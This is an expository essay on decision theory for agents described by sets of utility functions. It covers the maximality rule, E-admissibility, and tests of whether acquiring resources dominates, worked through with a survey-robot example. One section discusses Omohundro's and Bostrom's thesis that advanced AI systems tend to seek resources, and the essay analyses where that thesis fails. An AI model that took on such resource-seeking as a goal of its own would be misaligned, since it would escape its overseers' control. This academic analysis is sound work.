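# When acquiring resources is best under every admissible utility function: the maximality rule and its limits

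## Agents described by a set of utility functions

Decision theorists usually describe an agent by a single utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent likes better. But some agents have no single ranking of outcomes, such as a committee whose members disagree, or a machine whose designers gave it two objectives and no rule for trading one off against the other. Economists and philosophers describe such agents by a set of utility functions instead. Each function in the set is admissible, meaning that it is an acceptable way to score outcomes given the agent's goals. The agent has a settled preference between two outcomes only when all the admissible functions rank them the same way. Whether it has reason to gather energy, money or computing power therefore depends on whether doing so is better under every admissible function.

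### Expected utility and the completeness axiom

Actions seldom have certain results, so the theory compares lotteries. A lottery p gives each outcome z a probability p(z), and its expected utility under a utility function u is the probability-weighted average:

E(p, u) = p(z₁)u(z₁) + p(z₂)u(z₂) + …

If a rock sample has utility 1 and an empty tray has utility 0, a lottery with a 30 percent chance of a sample and a 70 percent chance of an empty tray has an expected utility of 0.3. An expected utility maximizer picks an available lottery with the highest expected utility.

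John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that this description fits any agent whose preferences between lotteries obey a few axioms. The preferences must be transitive: an agent that likes p at least as much as q, and q at least as much as r, likes p at least as much as r. They must satisfy independence, so that mixing p and q with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. They must be continuous, which rules out sudden reversals as probabilities shift by tiny amounts. Finally, they must be complete. Nau (2006) defines this in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* to mean that, for any two acts, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other.

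The completeness axiom puts all options on one scale. *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (Bales, Cohen and Handfield) points out that a single utility function cannot represent a pair of options that the agent is unable to rank, since one of any two different real numbers is larger. The axiom has had doubters from the beginning. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern, who thought it "very dubious" whether the idealization was appropriate, and Robert Aumann, who found completeness, alone among the axioms, "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

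There are several reasons to doubt completeness. Nau mentions that agents have limited powers of discrimination and that members of a group may disagree. A single buyer can be in much the same position as a group. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) gives the example of someone choosing a car by price, fuel efficiency, safety and style. Bales and colleagues argue that because there are infinitely many possible outcomes, keeping a coherent ranking of all of them might take unlimited computation, which is impossible for a finite agent, and a norm of rationality should not demand the impossible. They do not expect this to persuade defenders of the orthodox theory, who can treat completeness as an ideal that real agents approach.

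### Gaps are not ties

An agent with no preference between two options might regard them as equally good, or its preferences might be incomplete. Bales and colleagues illustrate the difference with a choice between bowling and a picnic. Suppose someone has no preference between the two, and the tram fare to the picnic then falls by ten cents, making the picnic slightly better. If an agent is indifferent between two options, whatever it prefers to one it must also prefer to the other, so someone who was indifferent would now prefer the picnic to bowling. Yet many people would still have no preference, and that does not seem irrational. They have a preferential gap, which means that they prefer neither option, and a small improvement to one does not make them prefer it.

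Gaps are hard to detect from behavior because an agent may pick either option whether it faces a tie or a gap. The data used to align AI systems with human values also hide gaps, since the people who supply the data generally have to name a winner in every comparison. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) concludes that current alignment procedure is "flawed from the start", and notes that forced answers can make a fully rational person look less than rational. Someone with the picnic gap might pick bowling over the cheaper picnic on Monday and the more expensive picnic over bowling on Tuesday. Combined with their preference for the cheaper picnic over the more expensive one, these answers form a cycle. An analyst who assumes completeness will read the cycle as an error, but a well-designed series of questions could reveal the gap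 through the same pattern.

The main defense of completeness starts from such cycles. Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a talk by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, relies on the claim that any agent must behave as if it maximized the expected value of some utility function, or else be open to losing resources for nothing it values. An agent with the preference gap in the picnic example could pay a cent to exchange the more expensive picnic for the cheaper one, swap that for bowling, then swap bowling for the more expensive picnic, ending where it began with a cent less. Bales and colleagues accept that such an agent is vulnerable, but suggest that it may avoid the loss if it makes plans or takes its past choices into account. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is also skeptical that the threat of sure losses would turn every well-optimized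 agent into an expected utility maximizer. The exploitation works only if the agent ignores how it acquired what it holds. The argument is about sequences of trades, and it gives no reason to think that an agent must be able to rank the options in a single choice.

### A survey robot with two admissible utilities

For example, a survey robot might have 10 units of energy, each of which can map one plot or collect one sample. One admissible utility function counts plots and the other counts samples, and the robot's goals include no rate of exchange between them. The pair (6, 4) means six plots and four samples.

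The robot prefers (5, 5) to (4, 4) because both counts are higher. It has a gap between (6, 4) and (4, 6) because each is higher on one count and lower on the other. It is indifferent between a certain (5, 5) and a coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10), because the flip yields five plots and five samples on average and so has the same expected utility as (5, 5) under both utility functions.

A harder case is the choice between (5, 5) and (5, 4), since (5, 4) leaves one unit of the robot's energy unspent. The option (5, 5) is better on the sample count and equal on the plot count. One option strongly dominates another if it has higher expected utility on every admissible utility function. It weakly dominates the other if its expected utility is at least as high on every admissible function and higher on at least one. So (5, 5) only weakly dominates (5, 4), and theories of incomplete preference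 differ over whether weak dominance amounts to a preference.

### What the representation theorems establish

The robot's two utility functions were given. A representation theorem instead shows that if preferences satisfy certain axioms, there are utility functions that reproduce them.

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, began this line of work with a theory that parallels von Neumann and Morgenstern's but does not assume completeness. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, explains that Aumann's approach looks for a single function that gives p a higher expected utility than q whenever the agent prefers p to q, and an equal one whenever the agent is indifferent. Maximizing such a function always leads to an option that the agent ranks below no alternative. But a higher expected utility does not always reflect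 a preference, because the function also ranks pairs between which the agent has no preference, and we cannot tell from the function which pairs those are. In a correction to the 1962 paper, Aumann (1964) reported that one theorem was false as first stated, and that it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preference order, or under a stronger continuity assumption.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok supplied the missing direction in 2004 by moving from one function to a set. Leonetti restates their result. A preference over lotteries is reflexive, transitive, independent and suitably continuous if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that

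the agent weakly prefers p to q exactly when E(p, u) ≥ E(q, u) for every u in U.

The agent's preferences need not be complete, and they depend on agreement among its utility functions. If all the functions rate lotteries p and q equally, the agent is indifferent. If some favor p and others favor q, the agent has a preference gap between them. If at least one favors p and none favors q, the agent strictly prefers p, a condition called weak dominance.

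The theorem also establishes how much about an agent's set can be inferred from its preferences. Two sets represent the same preferences when they differ only by rescaling functions, adding constants to them, or including weighted averages of functions already there (and limits of these). Weighted averages add nothing because an option that does at least as well on plots and at least as well on samples also does at least as well on any weighted sum of the two. The number of functions in a set therefore means little, and the set carries no weights that would make one member more important than another. Leonetti also shows that, for lotteries with finitely many possible results, the equivalence holds if there are finitely or countably many outcomes, but fails for some preferences if there are uncountably many. The robot has only a few dozen outcomes, so the equivalence holds for it.

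Evren's own theorem matches strong dominance, under which the agent strictly prefers p to q exactly when E(p, u) > E(q, u) for every u in the set. Its distinguishing axiom is another form of continuity, which requires a strict preference to survive any sufficiently small change to either lottery. A strict preference for (5, 5) over (5, 4) would violate this axiom, because even a tiny risk of losing a mapped plot would bring the (5, 5) plan's expected plot count below five, and the robot's two utilities would no longer agree.

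Each version has a drawback. Under Evren's, as he acknowledges, the agent may fail to prefer an option that is better on one utility function and worse on none. Under the 2004 version, maximizing a single function in the set can lead to an option the agent rejects. For example, a robot that considered only plots would be indifferent between finishing with (5, 4) and with (5, 5). Evren therefore interprets his own set as a collection of possible selves, any of which the agent might act on, and the 2004 set as a coalition of individuals who act by agreement. The maximality rule lets an agent choose any option that no available alternative dominates, using the strong sense of dominance unless otherwise specified.

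The indecision described so far is about what is worth having, but an agent can also be undecided about what to believe. *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill 2016) discusses bets on an urn of black and white balls when the bettor's only evidence about the mix is fifteen draws. Standard models of such cases use a set of probability distributions with one utility function. Nau notes that when probabilities and utilities both vary, the set of probability and utility pairs is typically not convex, which makes the usual geometric proofs hard to apply. If the probabilities are fixed and shared, the expectation of every admissible utility function is computed over the same lottery, so any difference in how the functions rank options comes from indecision about value alone.

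### Indeterminate goals and unknown goals

A set of utility functions can also represent an observer's uncertainty about an agent's goal. Suppose an engineer finds a survey robot without its documentation and knows only that it maximizes either plots or samples. The engineer may write down the same two functions as before, but this robot has one definite goal, and the engineer doesn't know which of the two it is.

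In Tarsney's framework, every agent maximizes the expectation of one utility function, and a randomly generated function models an observer's ignorance of which one. He requires the random draw to treat all outcomes alike and to rule out no assignment of utilities in advance. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, similarly asks what instrumental rationality favors when an agent's desires are randomly selected. Both add a probability distribution over utility functions, which the representation theorems do not supply.

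When all the utility functions in the set agree, the conclusion holds under either reading. A robot with indeterminate goals prefers (5, 5) to (4, 4), and the engineer can be sure that the undocumented robot does too. The readings differ when the functions disagree. Nothing the robot can do with 10 units beats (5, 5) on both counts, so the maximality rule permits a robot with indeterminate goals to choose it. The undocumented robot will choose (10, 0) if it counts plots and (0, 10) if it counts samples, so (5, 5) would be a mistake either way. "Permitted" therefore describes the options of an agent whose own goals are unsettled. For the observer, disagreement means only that the robot's preference is unknown. Adding a weighted average that values plots and samples equally changes no unanimous ranking, but it matters when the set represents ignorance, because the engineer can no longer rule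 out (5, 5).

### The claim that resources serve almost any goal

In the study of artificial intelligence, the best-known argument from agreement among goals concerns resources. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", including a drive to acquire resources. In a later article in *Issues* magazine, he gave the example of a robot that values only winning at chess and so seeks computing power and money, and he extended the argument to any goal that needs physical or computational resources. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. He proposed that certain instrumental values would help an agent succeed under "a wide range of final goals" and in many situations, so many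 intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He included resources because mature technology could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose, but he allowed that an agent that cannot acquire them easily, or that has powerful competitors, may find that gathering more is not worthwhile. Both Omohundro and Bostrom consider agents that each have a settled goal, and a "wide range" of goals is not all goals. For an agent described by a set of utility functions, the agreement has to hold across every function in the set, and it fails if even one ranks another option higher.

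The robot then finds a battery that would add 4 units of energy to its original 10. In the basic version of the case, collecting the battery uses no resources and affects nothing else, and neither utility function gives any weight to holding it. With 14 units, the robot could map 14 plots, collect 14 samples, or do some of each. For every way of spending 10 units, some way of spending 14 yields two more plots and two more samples. Taking the battery is required if the maximality rule excludes every option that leaves it behind, merely permitted if the rule allows options both with and without it, and ruled out if the rule excludes every option that includes taking it.

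## The maximality rule and how it differs from choosing a best option

An agent with one utility function can look for a best option, meaning one that scores at least as high as every alternative. With several utility functions there may be no such option. If the survey robot has to choose between mapping ten plots and collecting ten samples, each plan is worse than the other on one count. The maximality rule sets a lower bar: an option only has to be undominated. For a menu S of available options and a utility set U, the permitted options are

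M(S) = {x in S : no y in S has E(y, u) > E(x, u) for every u in U}.

In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999), the philosopher Isaac Levi traces the word "maximal" to Amartya Sen's 1970 book on social choice, the theory of how groups rank options. Levi also notes that the statistician Peter Walley used the word in 1991 for agents with imprecise probabilities. Most work on the rule follows Walley and gives the agent a set of probability distributions and one utility function. The results used here also apply to sets of utility functions because the arithmetic is the same. For example, a bet that pays 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if tails has the same form as a plan that scores 10 on plots and 0 on samples. The probability of heads corresponds to the weight on plots.

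### Deleting what another option beats

To apply the rule, the robot computes each plan's expected score on every function, compares the plans two at a time, and deletes any plan that another beats on every function. It may then choose any plan that remains. If the plans are (6, 4), (5, 5) and (4, 4), the robot deletes (4, 4), because (5, 5) beats it on both functions, and may choose either of the others. Dominance is transitive, meaning that a plan that beats another also beats every plan the other beats. The order of the comparisons therefore does not matter, and at least one plan always remains from a finite menu.

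Bradley (2015), in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, distinguishes maximal options from optimal ones, which are at least as good as every other option on the menu. When preferences are incomplete, there is often no optimal option. If there is one, and weak dominance counts as a preference, the optimal and maximal options are the same.

Surviving the maximality rule is a weak recommendation. Bradley compares it to a vegetarian crossing the meat dishes off a menu, which does not make the remaining dishes equally good. Adding an option can also eliminate one survivor but not another. Suppose the robot can choose (10, 0) or (0, 10), and then (11, 1) becomes available. The new plan eliminates (10, 0) but not (0, 10), which could not happen if the original two plans were tied.

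### A gain that one utility function does not count

Suppose the robot finds a spare memory card that would let it map two more plots but would not help it collect samples. Taking the card turns (5, 5) into (7, 5), so taking it only weakly dominates leaving it. The robot must take the card if the rule uses weak dominance, but may leave it if the rule uses strong dominance, because a single admissible function that gives the gain no value is enough to make leaving it permissible.

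Bradley considers weak dominance sufficient reason to reject an option. Walley's original rule also goes beyond strong dominance. Troffaes (2018) explains in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* that the rule discards an option if another does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. If we substitute the robot's two counts for states, Walley's version would also require taking the card.

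A tiny change in payoffs can change whether weak dominance excludes an option. Bradley imagines a coin of unknown bias and two bets. One pays £1 if the next toss lands heads, and the other pays £1 only if the next ten tosses all land heads. The bets are worth the same if the coin always or never lands heads, and the single-toss bet is better for every bias in between. Weak dominance therefore excludes the ten-toss bet, while strong dominance does not. But if the ten-toss bet pays an extra penny whatever happens, neither version excludes it, because it is worth a penny more when the coin never lands heads. Bradley calls such bets "almost dominated" and would like a rule that excludes them. Similarly, a robot choosing between expected counts of (9, 5) and (1, 5.01) may take the second, giving up eight plots for a hundredth of a sample.

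### A permitted plan that no weighting ranks first

Suppose switching between the robot's camera and its drill uses 2 of its 10 units of energy. The robot can map ten plots, collect ten samples, or switch once and do four of each. The table gives each plan's score on the two functions and on a weighted average that puts weight w on plots and 1 − w on samples. The last row is a fair coin toss between A and B, which the robot cannot yet choose.

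| Option | Plots | Samples | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10w |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Toss between A and B | 5 | 5 | 5 |

All three plans are maximal. A beats C on plots but loses on samples, and B does the reverse. But C scores higher than A only if w is below 0.4, and higher than B only if w is above 0.6, so no weighting makes C the best plan.

Levi's preferred rule, E-admissibility, excludes C. It permits an option only if a single admissible function ranks that option at least as high as every alternative. Maximality permits an option if, for each alternative, some admissible function ranks the option at least as high as that alternative, and the function may differ from one alternative to the next. C is maximal because the sample count ranks it at least as high as A, and the plot count ranks it at least as high as B. Every E-admissible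 option is maximal, and the two rules always agree when there are only two options, because each option then has only one alternative.

E-admissibility also depends on whether the utility set includes weighted averages. If the robot had a plan that achieved (6, 6), neither the plot count nor the sample count would rank it above both A and B, but their equal average would. Adding the averages to the set therefore makes (6, 6) E-admissible, but it doesn't change which plans are maximal.

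Gamma-maximin, a more cautious rule, picks only C. It finds each option's lowest expected utility on any admissible function and selects the option for which this is highest. C's lowest score is 4, while A and B can each score 0. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003), in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, use a case with the same structure to separate the three rules. Two bets each pay 1 in one of two states, a third option pays 0.4 in both, and the probability of each state lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Maximality permits all three options, E-admissibility permits only the two bets, and gamma-maximin selects only the sure 0.4. For sets of utility functions, gamma-maximin has an extra difficulty because it compares a number of plots with a number of samples. Adding 20 to every sample score leaves the robot's preferences unchanged, but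 it would make A the gamma-maximin choice, with a lowest score of 10.

If the robot can toss the coin, the toss strongly dominates C, so maximality excludes C as well. Adding a mixture like this can never exclude an E-admissible option. Some admissible utility function ranks that option first, and on that function the value of any mixture of its rivals is an average of values no higher than the option's own.

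When the menu contains every mixture of its options, the two rules permit the same choices, provided the utility set also contains its weighted averages and its boundary. To see why, we can draw each option as a point, with plots on one axis and samples on the other. The mixtures fill in the region between the points, leaving no dents. So if no point in the region is higher than x on both axes, a straight line through x separates the region from all the points that would beat x. The slope of that line gives a pair of weights under which x has the highest score in the region.

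Walley thought it reasonable to assume that menus contain all such mixtures. Levi replies that such menus are the exception, and that if every menu had to include all mixtures, nobody could ever face a choice between just two options. A machine that can generate random numbers may be able to mix options easily, but it also has to carry out whichever plan the draw selects, which makes this a choice over several steps.

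### The dispute over pairwise comparison

Levi's main objection to maximality is that comparing options in pairs discards information. In one of his examples, an agent that knows nothing about the probability of a hypothesis can accept either of two bets or refuse both. One bet gains $55 if the hypothesis is true and loses $45 if it is false. The other gains $55 if the hypothesis is false and loses $45 if it is true. Refusing is never best, because at any probability one of the bets has an expected gain of at least $5. Levi then changes the stakes so that each bet gains $45 or loses $55. Refusing is now best whenever the probability is between 45 and 55 percent. E-admissibility permits refusal only in the changed version, while maximality permits it in both. Maximality likewise permits either (4, 4) or (6, 6) when it is offered alongside A and B, although equal weights make (6, 6) the best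 plan and no weights make (4, 4) best.

Levi argues that nobody should judge an option admissible if no permissible way of evaluating it makes it best, just as nobody should judge a proposition true after ruling it out as impossible. In 1980 he had accepted maximality in certain special cases, but he withdrew that view after criticism from Teddy Seidenfeld.

Bradley's case for maximality starts from a consistency condition that Sen called gamma. If an agent may choose steak over fish, and may choose steak over chicken, it should be allowed to choose steak when all three are on the menu. E-admissibility violates this condition because it permits C against A alone and against B alone, but forbids C when both are available. Bradley adds that E-admissibility, though stricter, does not even remove the almost dominated bets. Levi accepts the inconsistency but denies that it is a fault, on the grounds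 that choosing an admissible option does not commit the agent to calling it best under every evaluation.

Bradley concludes that avoiding dominated options is necessary but not sufficient for rational choice, and that every stricter rule Bradley examines has some flaw. This seems right for C. A robot that is forbidden to choose C has no available plan that it prefers to C. Once it can toss the coin, it has such a plan, but then maximality excludes C too.

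Schervish and colleagues extend the argument against pairwise comparison to menus that already include every mixture. Their example has three states and a set of probability distributions with part of one edge missing. One option pays 0.2 for certain, another pays 1 in the first state and nothing otherwise, and a third, g, pays −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2 in the three states. g would tie for best under the missing distributions, but it is not best under any distribution in the set, so E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality permits it, because no mixture of the other two options beats g under every distribution in the set. Adding back the end point of the missing part makes g E-admissible but does not change which options maximality permits, so pairwise comparisons cannot distinguish the two sets. The example depends on the missing part of the edge, and a set made up of a finite list of utility functions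 and all their weighted averages includes all its edges. For an agent with such a set, like the robot, the two rules therefore differ only on menus that lack some mixtures.

De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, reduces the disagreement to two axioms, for agents with a set of probability distributions and finite menus. Both rules satisfy a group of background conditions. One is that adding the same gamble to every option changes no choice. Another, roughly, is that if one option is better than another, the agent would pay some small positive price to swap the worse for the better. De Bock then adds one of the following:

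- **Binary choice:** an agent may choose an option from a menu exactly when it may choose that option against each rival separately. Together with the background conditions, this yields maximality.
- **Mixing:** if an agent rejects an option once mixtures of its rivals join the menu, it must already reject the option without them. Together with the background conditions, this yields E-admissibility.

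An agent that satisfies both axioms maximizes expected utility under a single probability distribution. An agent whose evaluations are indeterminate must therefore violate one of the axioms. Maximality violates mixing, because it permits C until the coin toss becomes available, and E-admissibility violates binary choice.

### Undominated choice in the laboratory

Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, tested how closely people's choices follow rules of this kind. The experiment had 282 participants and ran at the University of St Andrews between 2019 and 2021. Each participant saw 50 menus offering two, three or four of six possible pairs of £10 gift cards, and could select more than one pair from a menu. Half the participants had to select something from every menu, while the other half could postpone the choice.

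At the end, the experimenter drew one menu at random, and the participant received a pair of cards from it and up to £2.40 in cash. Participants who now wanted a pair outside their earlier selection received £1.20, and those who had postponed received £2.10. Anyone who had selected the whole menu received a random pair from it and the full £2.40. Gerasimou dropped nine people who had always postponed or always selected everything, leaving 273.

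Gerasimou compared each person's selections with three models. Under utility maximization, people have complete preferences and select all the best items. Under undominated choice, people have incomplete preferences and select every item that is not worse than another on the menu, as the maximality rule would permit. Under dominant choice, people with incomplete preferences select an item only if it is at least as good as all the others, and otherwise postpone choosing. Gerasimou counted a model as a good fit if its predictions were within 10 percent of the person's selections, with partial credit when the predictions and selections overlapped.

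According to Gerasimou's 2026 data deposit, about 55 percent of participants fit one of the models well. Utility maximization best described 33 percent, and the two models of incomplete preferences together best described 22 percent, so undominated choice alone accounts for at most 22 percent. But when preferences are complete, the utility set has one member, and the maximality rule agrees with utility maximization. If utility maximizers are counted too, between 33 and 55 percent of participants chose roughly as the rule describes.

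Having to choose also made people less consistent. Of the 138 people who had to choose, 5 made choices that fit utility maximization perfectly, compared with 17 of the 135 who could postpone. The second count excludes the menus where people postponed.

The evidence for incomplete preferences is mixed. *Identifying Choice Correspondences* (Bouacida, 2021) reports an experiment with four paid tasks in which complete and transitive preferences could explain 40 percent of the observed choice patterns. Allowing for incomplete preferences did not increase that share. Both experiments used rewards without risk, so neither tests how people compare expected utilities.

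### Testing whether acquisition dominates

To find out whether the robot must acquire something, compare a plan a that includes the acquisition with a plan d that declines it. On an admissible function u, the gain from acquiring is

g(u) = E(a, u) − E(d, u).

If the smallest gain over the whole utility set is above zero, acquiring strongly dominates declining. Troffaes describes the corresponding test for sets of probabilities, where finding the smallest expected difference is a linear program. This is a standard optimization problem in which the quantity to minimize and the constraints are all linear. With utility sets, the unknowns are the utilities of the outcomes:

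g(u) = [a(z₁) − d(z₁)]u(z₁) + [a(z₂) − d(z₂)]u(z₂) + …

The terms in square brackets are differences between known probabilities, so the gain is linear in the unknown utilities. Minimizing the gain is therefore a linear program if the utility set is a polytope, a bounded shape defined by finitely many linear constraints. For example, the constraint that outcome z₁ is at least as good as outcome z₂ is written u(z₁) ≥ u(z₂). The utilities also need a fixed scale, such as 0 for an agreed worst outcome and 1 for an agreed best one. Otherwise, shrinking all the utilities toward zero would shrink the gain toward zero too, so the minimum could never be positive.

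Suppose the robot's designers say only that a plot is worth between half as much and twice as much as a sample. The weight w on plots then lies between 1/3 and 2/3. If an acquisition turns (5, 5) into (8, 4), the gain is 3w − (1 − w), or 4w − 1. A linear function on a polytope reaches its minimum at a corner, so we only need to check the two ends of this range. The gain is 1/3 at w = 1/3 and 5/3 at w = 2/3, so acquiring dominates. If the designers had said nothing about relative worth, the robot would have a preferential gap, because w could also be 0, where the gain is −1.

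The maximality test must score both plans with the same function. Under a cruder test, interval dominance, one plan beats another only if its lowest score exceeds the other's highest. By that test (11, 1) doesn't beat (10, 0), even though both of its numbers are higher, because its lowest score is 1 and the other plan's highest is 10. Troffaes recommends interval dominance as a quick first filter because n options require 2n calculations, compared with n² − n for maximality. For 20 plans, that is 40 calculations instead of 380.

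When the menu contains only a and d, the smallest and largest gains settle whether acquiring is required, merely permitted or ruled out.

| Smallest gain | Largest gain | Strong dominance | Weak dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | Above 0 | Required | Required |
| 0 | Above 0 | Permitted | Required |
| Below 0 | Above 0 | Permitted | Permitted |
| 0 | 0 | Permitted | Permitted |
| Below 0 | 0 | Permitted | Ruled out |
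| Below 0 | Below 0 | Ruled out | Ruled out |

When there are more plans to choose from, acquiring the resource is required if every plan without it is dominated by some plan with it. The dominating plan can be different each time. With the free battery from the basic case, and no energy lost to switching tools, (12, 2) dominates (10, 0), (7, 7) dominates (5, 5), and (2, 12) dominates (0, 10), so the robot must take the battery even though no single plan dominates all the others. Some uses of the battery are still unacceptable. For example, taking it and then doing nothing scores (0, 0), which (7, 7) dominates.

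Since every E-admissible option is maximal, if maximality requires or rules out acquiring, E-admissibility does too. But E-admissibility may rule out an acquisition that maximality permits. This would happen if C were the only plan that involved acquiring a second tool and the robot could not toss a coin between A and B.

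## Why a larger option set is never worse for a utility that controls the later choice

The tests so far compare one complete plan with another, but an agent often acquires something first and decides how to use it later. The robot could pick up the battery in the morning and choose between mapping and sampling at noon. The battery's value in the morning then depends on which options it will leave open at noon and how the robot will choose among them.

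An option set is the collection of lotteries over outcomes that an agent can bring about from a given position. Suppose that a utility function u controls the later choice, meaning that the agent will pick a lottery with the highest expected utility under u. The value of an option set S to u is then the best score it offers:

V(S, u) = the maximum of E(p, u) over all lotteries p in S.

Without the battery, the robot's option set has a value of 10 under both the plot count and the sample count. With the battery, its value is 14 under both. The plan that achieves each value differs between the two functions, because each value assumes that the robot will use that function to choose its plan.

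### Adding options cannot lower the best score

If S contains every lottery in T, then V(S, u) ≥ V(T, u) for every utility function u. To prove this, let q be a lottery in T with the highest expected utility under u. Since q is also in S, the best lottery in S has expected utility of at least E(q, u), which equals V(T, u).

The proof covers every function u because it does not depend on what u values. It does assume that u controls the later choice. If the robot's goals changed before noon, it could use the extra energy for something that has low utility under u.

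Some agents have indeterminate goals now but will settle on one admissible utility function u before the later choice. For them, the gain from acquiring under each u is V(S, u) − V(T, u). If S contains T, this gain is never negative, so the maximality rule never excludes acquiring. If the gain is positive under only some of the functions, as with the spare memory card, acquiring is required under weak dominance but not under strong dominance. The case is harder if the agent's goals are still indeterminate at noon, because no single function then controls the choice.

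Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied a similar problem in economics, where people choose a set of options now and a single item from it later. They have a preference for flexibility if they rank every set at least as high as each of its subsets. Such people may also strictly prefer the union of two sets to either set alone. A single known utility function cannot produce that pattern, since the best item in the union is already in one of the two sets. Kreps showed that people with these preferences choose as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. For the robot, a set containing only (10, 0) has value 10 under the plot count and 0 under the sample count, a set containing only (0, 10) has the reverse values, and their union has value 10 under both.

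Foster (1993), in *Notes on Effective Freedom*, ranked option sets using the preferences a person might turn out to have. One set offers at least as much "effective freedom" as another if its best item is at least as good as the other's under every one of those preferences. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives the example of Jill, a graduate who has so far been offered only civil engineering. Adding teaching to her options increases her effective freedom if she might come to prefer it, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The ranking doesn't require probabilities for her possible preferences.

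### Agreement among all utilities requires inclusion

If every ordering of a finite list of items is admissible, S can be at least as good as T for every utility function only if S contains T. If T has an item that S lacks, an ordering that puts this item first favors T. Foster notes that the effective freedom ranking becomes set inclusion when all orderings are admissible.

This argument does not carry over directly to lotteries. The expected utility of a coin toss between a sample and a map is the average of their utilities, so no utility function can rank the toss above both getting the sample for sure and getting the map for sure. Suppose S contains only the two sure outcomes and T contains only the toss. S does not contain T, but S is worth at least as much as T under every utility function.

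The exception disappears if the agent can toss the coin itself, because the toss is then also in S. The converse therefore assumes that S is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its lotteries. It also assumes that S is compact, which with finitely many outcomes means that S includes its boundary. This ensures that S has a best lottery for every utility function.

Under these assumptions, if T contains a lottery q outside S, some utility function values T more highly than S. The proof treats each lottery as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of the outcomes. By the separating hyperplane theorem, which *Support Functions* (Border, 2019) restates for this purpose, a flat surface can always separate a closed convex set from a point outside it. Expected utility is a weighted sum of probabilities, so lotteries with the same expected utility form a flat surface, and every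 flat surface corresponds to some utility function. Some function u therefore gives E(q, u) > E(p, u) for every p in S, so V(T, u) > V(S, u).

We can construct such a function by setting each outcome's utility to its probability under q minus its probability under the lottery in S closest to q. Suppose the robot's day can end with a sample, a map or a breakdown, and S contains every lottery with at least a 20 percent chance of a breakdown. T contains a lottery q with a 50 percent chance of a sample, 40 percent of a map and 10 percent of a breakdown. The closest lottery in S has chances of 45, 35 and 20 percent. The differences are 0.05, 0.05 and −0.1, which we can rescale to utilities of 1 for a sample, 1 for a map and 0 for a breakdown. With these utilities, q has an expected utility of 0.9, and no lottery in S has more than 0.8.

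So if U contains every utility function, and S is convex and compact,

V(S, u) ≥ V(T, u) for every u in U if and only if S contains T.

Border also proves that two sets have the same best value under every linear function exactly when they have the same closed convex hull, which is the set with all its mixtures and boundary points added. So if S is not convex, unanimity requires only that the closed convex hull of S contain T. Gallow proves a special case in which each set has one member. If two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favor each act over the other.

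Agreement among all utility functions is therefore easily broken. If the battery's weight keeps the robot from reaching a certain ridge, a utility function that counts only maps of that ridge will rank leaving the battery behind above taking it, however much energy the battery holds.

### Agreement among a smaller set of utilities

Most agents' goals rule out many utility functions, and the remaining functions may all rank one option set above another even when neither set contains the other. Foster describes a film fan, Kamala, who on some nights wants dance scenes without fights and on other nights wants fights without dancing. She ranks four films w, x, y, z from best to worst when she wants dancing, and in reverse order when she wants fights. Every pair of films is ordered differently in the two rankings, but she is better off choosing from {w, z} than from {x, y} in either mood, because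 w is the best film for one mood and z is the best for the other.

Foster contrasts this with a stricter relation proposed by Amartya Sen, which first finds the rankings of individual films that all the preferences share and only then compares sets. Kamala's two moods share no rankings, so Sen's relation cannot compare {w, z} with {x, y}.

The maximality rule is closer to Sen's relation, since it looks for one plan that beats another on every function, while V lets each function use a different plan. Under some conditions the two kinds of agreement coincide. Neither Foster nor Tarsney gives the following result, which is a fresh derivation from the minimax theorem, a standard result in game theory. It assumes that there are finitely many outcomes, that S is convex and compact, and that U is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Then

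V(S, u) ≥ V(T, u) for every u in U

if and only if, for each lottery q in T, there is a single lottery p in S such that

E(p, u) ≥ E(q, u) for every u in U.

One direction is easy. If every lottery in T has such a match in S, then for any u, the match for T's best lottery scores at least V(T, u).

For the other direction, take any q in T and let f(p, u) = E(p, u) − E(q, u), the advantage of p over q under u. Suppose an opponent chooses u and then the agent chooses p from S. The agent can always keep f at zero or above, because its best reply scores V(S, u), which is at least V(T, u) and so at least E(q, u). We need to show that the agent can also keep f at zero or above when it chooses p before the opponent chooses u.

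The minimax theorem says that the order doesn't matter. Delatte (2022), in *Von Neumann–Sion minimax theorem*, states a version that requires one of the two sets to be convex and compact and the other only to be convex. The function f meets the theorem's other conditions because it is linear in p and linear in u. Writing "inf" for the greatest lower bound, which is the minimum if there is one, we get

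max over p in S of [inf over u in U of f(p, u)] = inf over u in U of [max over p in S of f(p, u)] ≥ 0.

A lottery p that reaches the maximum on the left is at least as good as q under every utility function in U, so p is the required match for q. If U contains all utility functions, only q is at least as good as q under all of them, so the condition reduces to inclusion.

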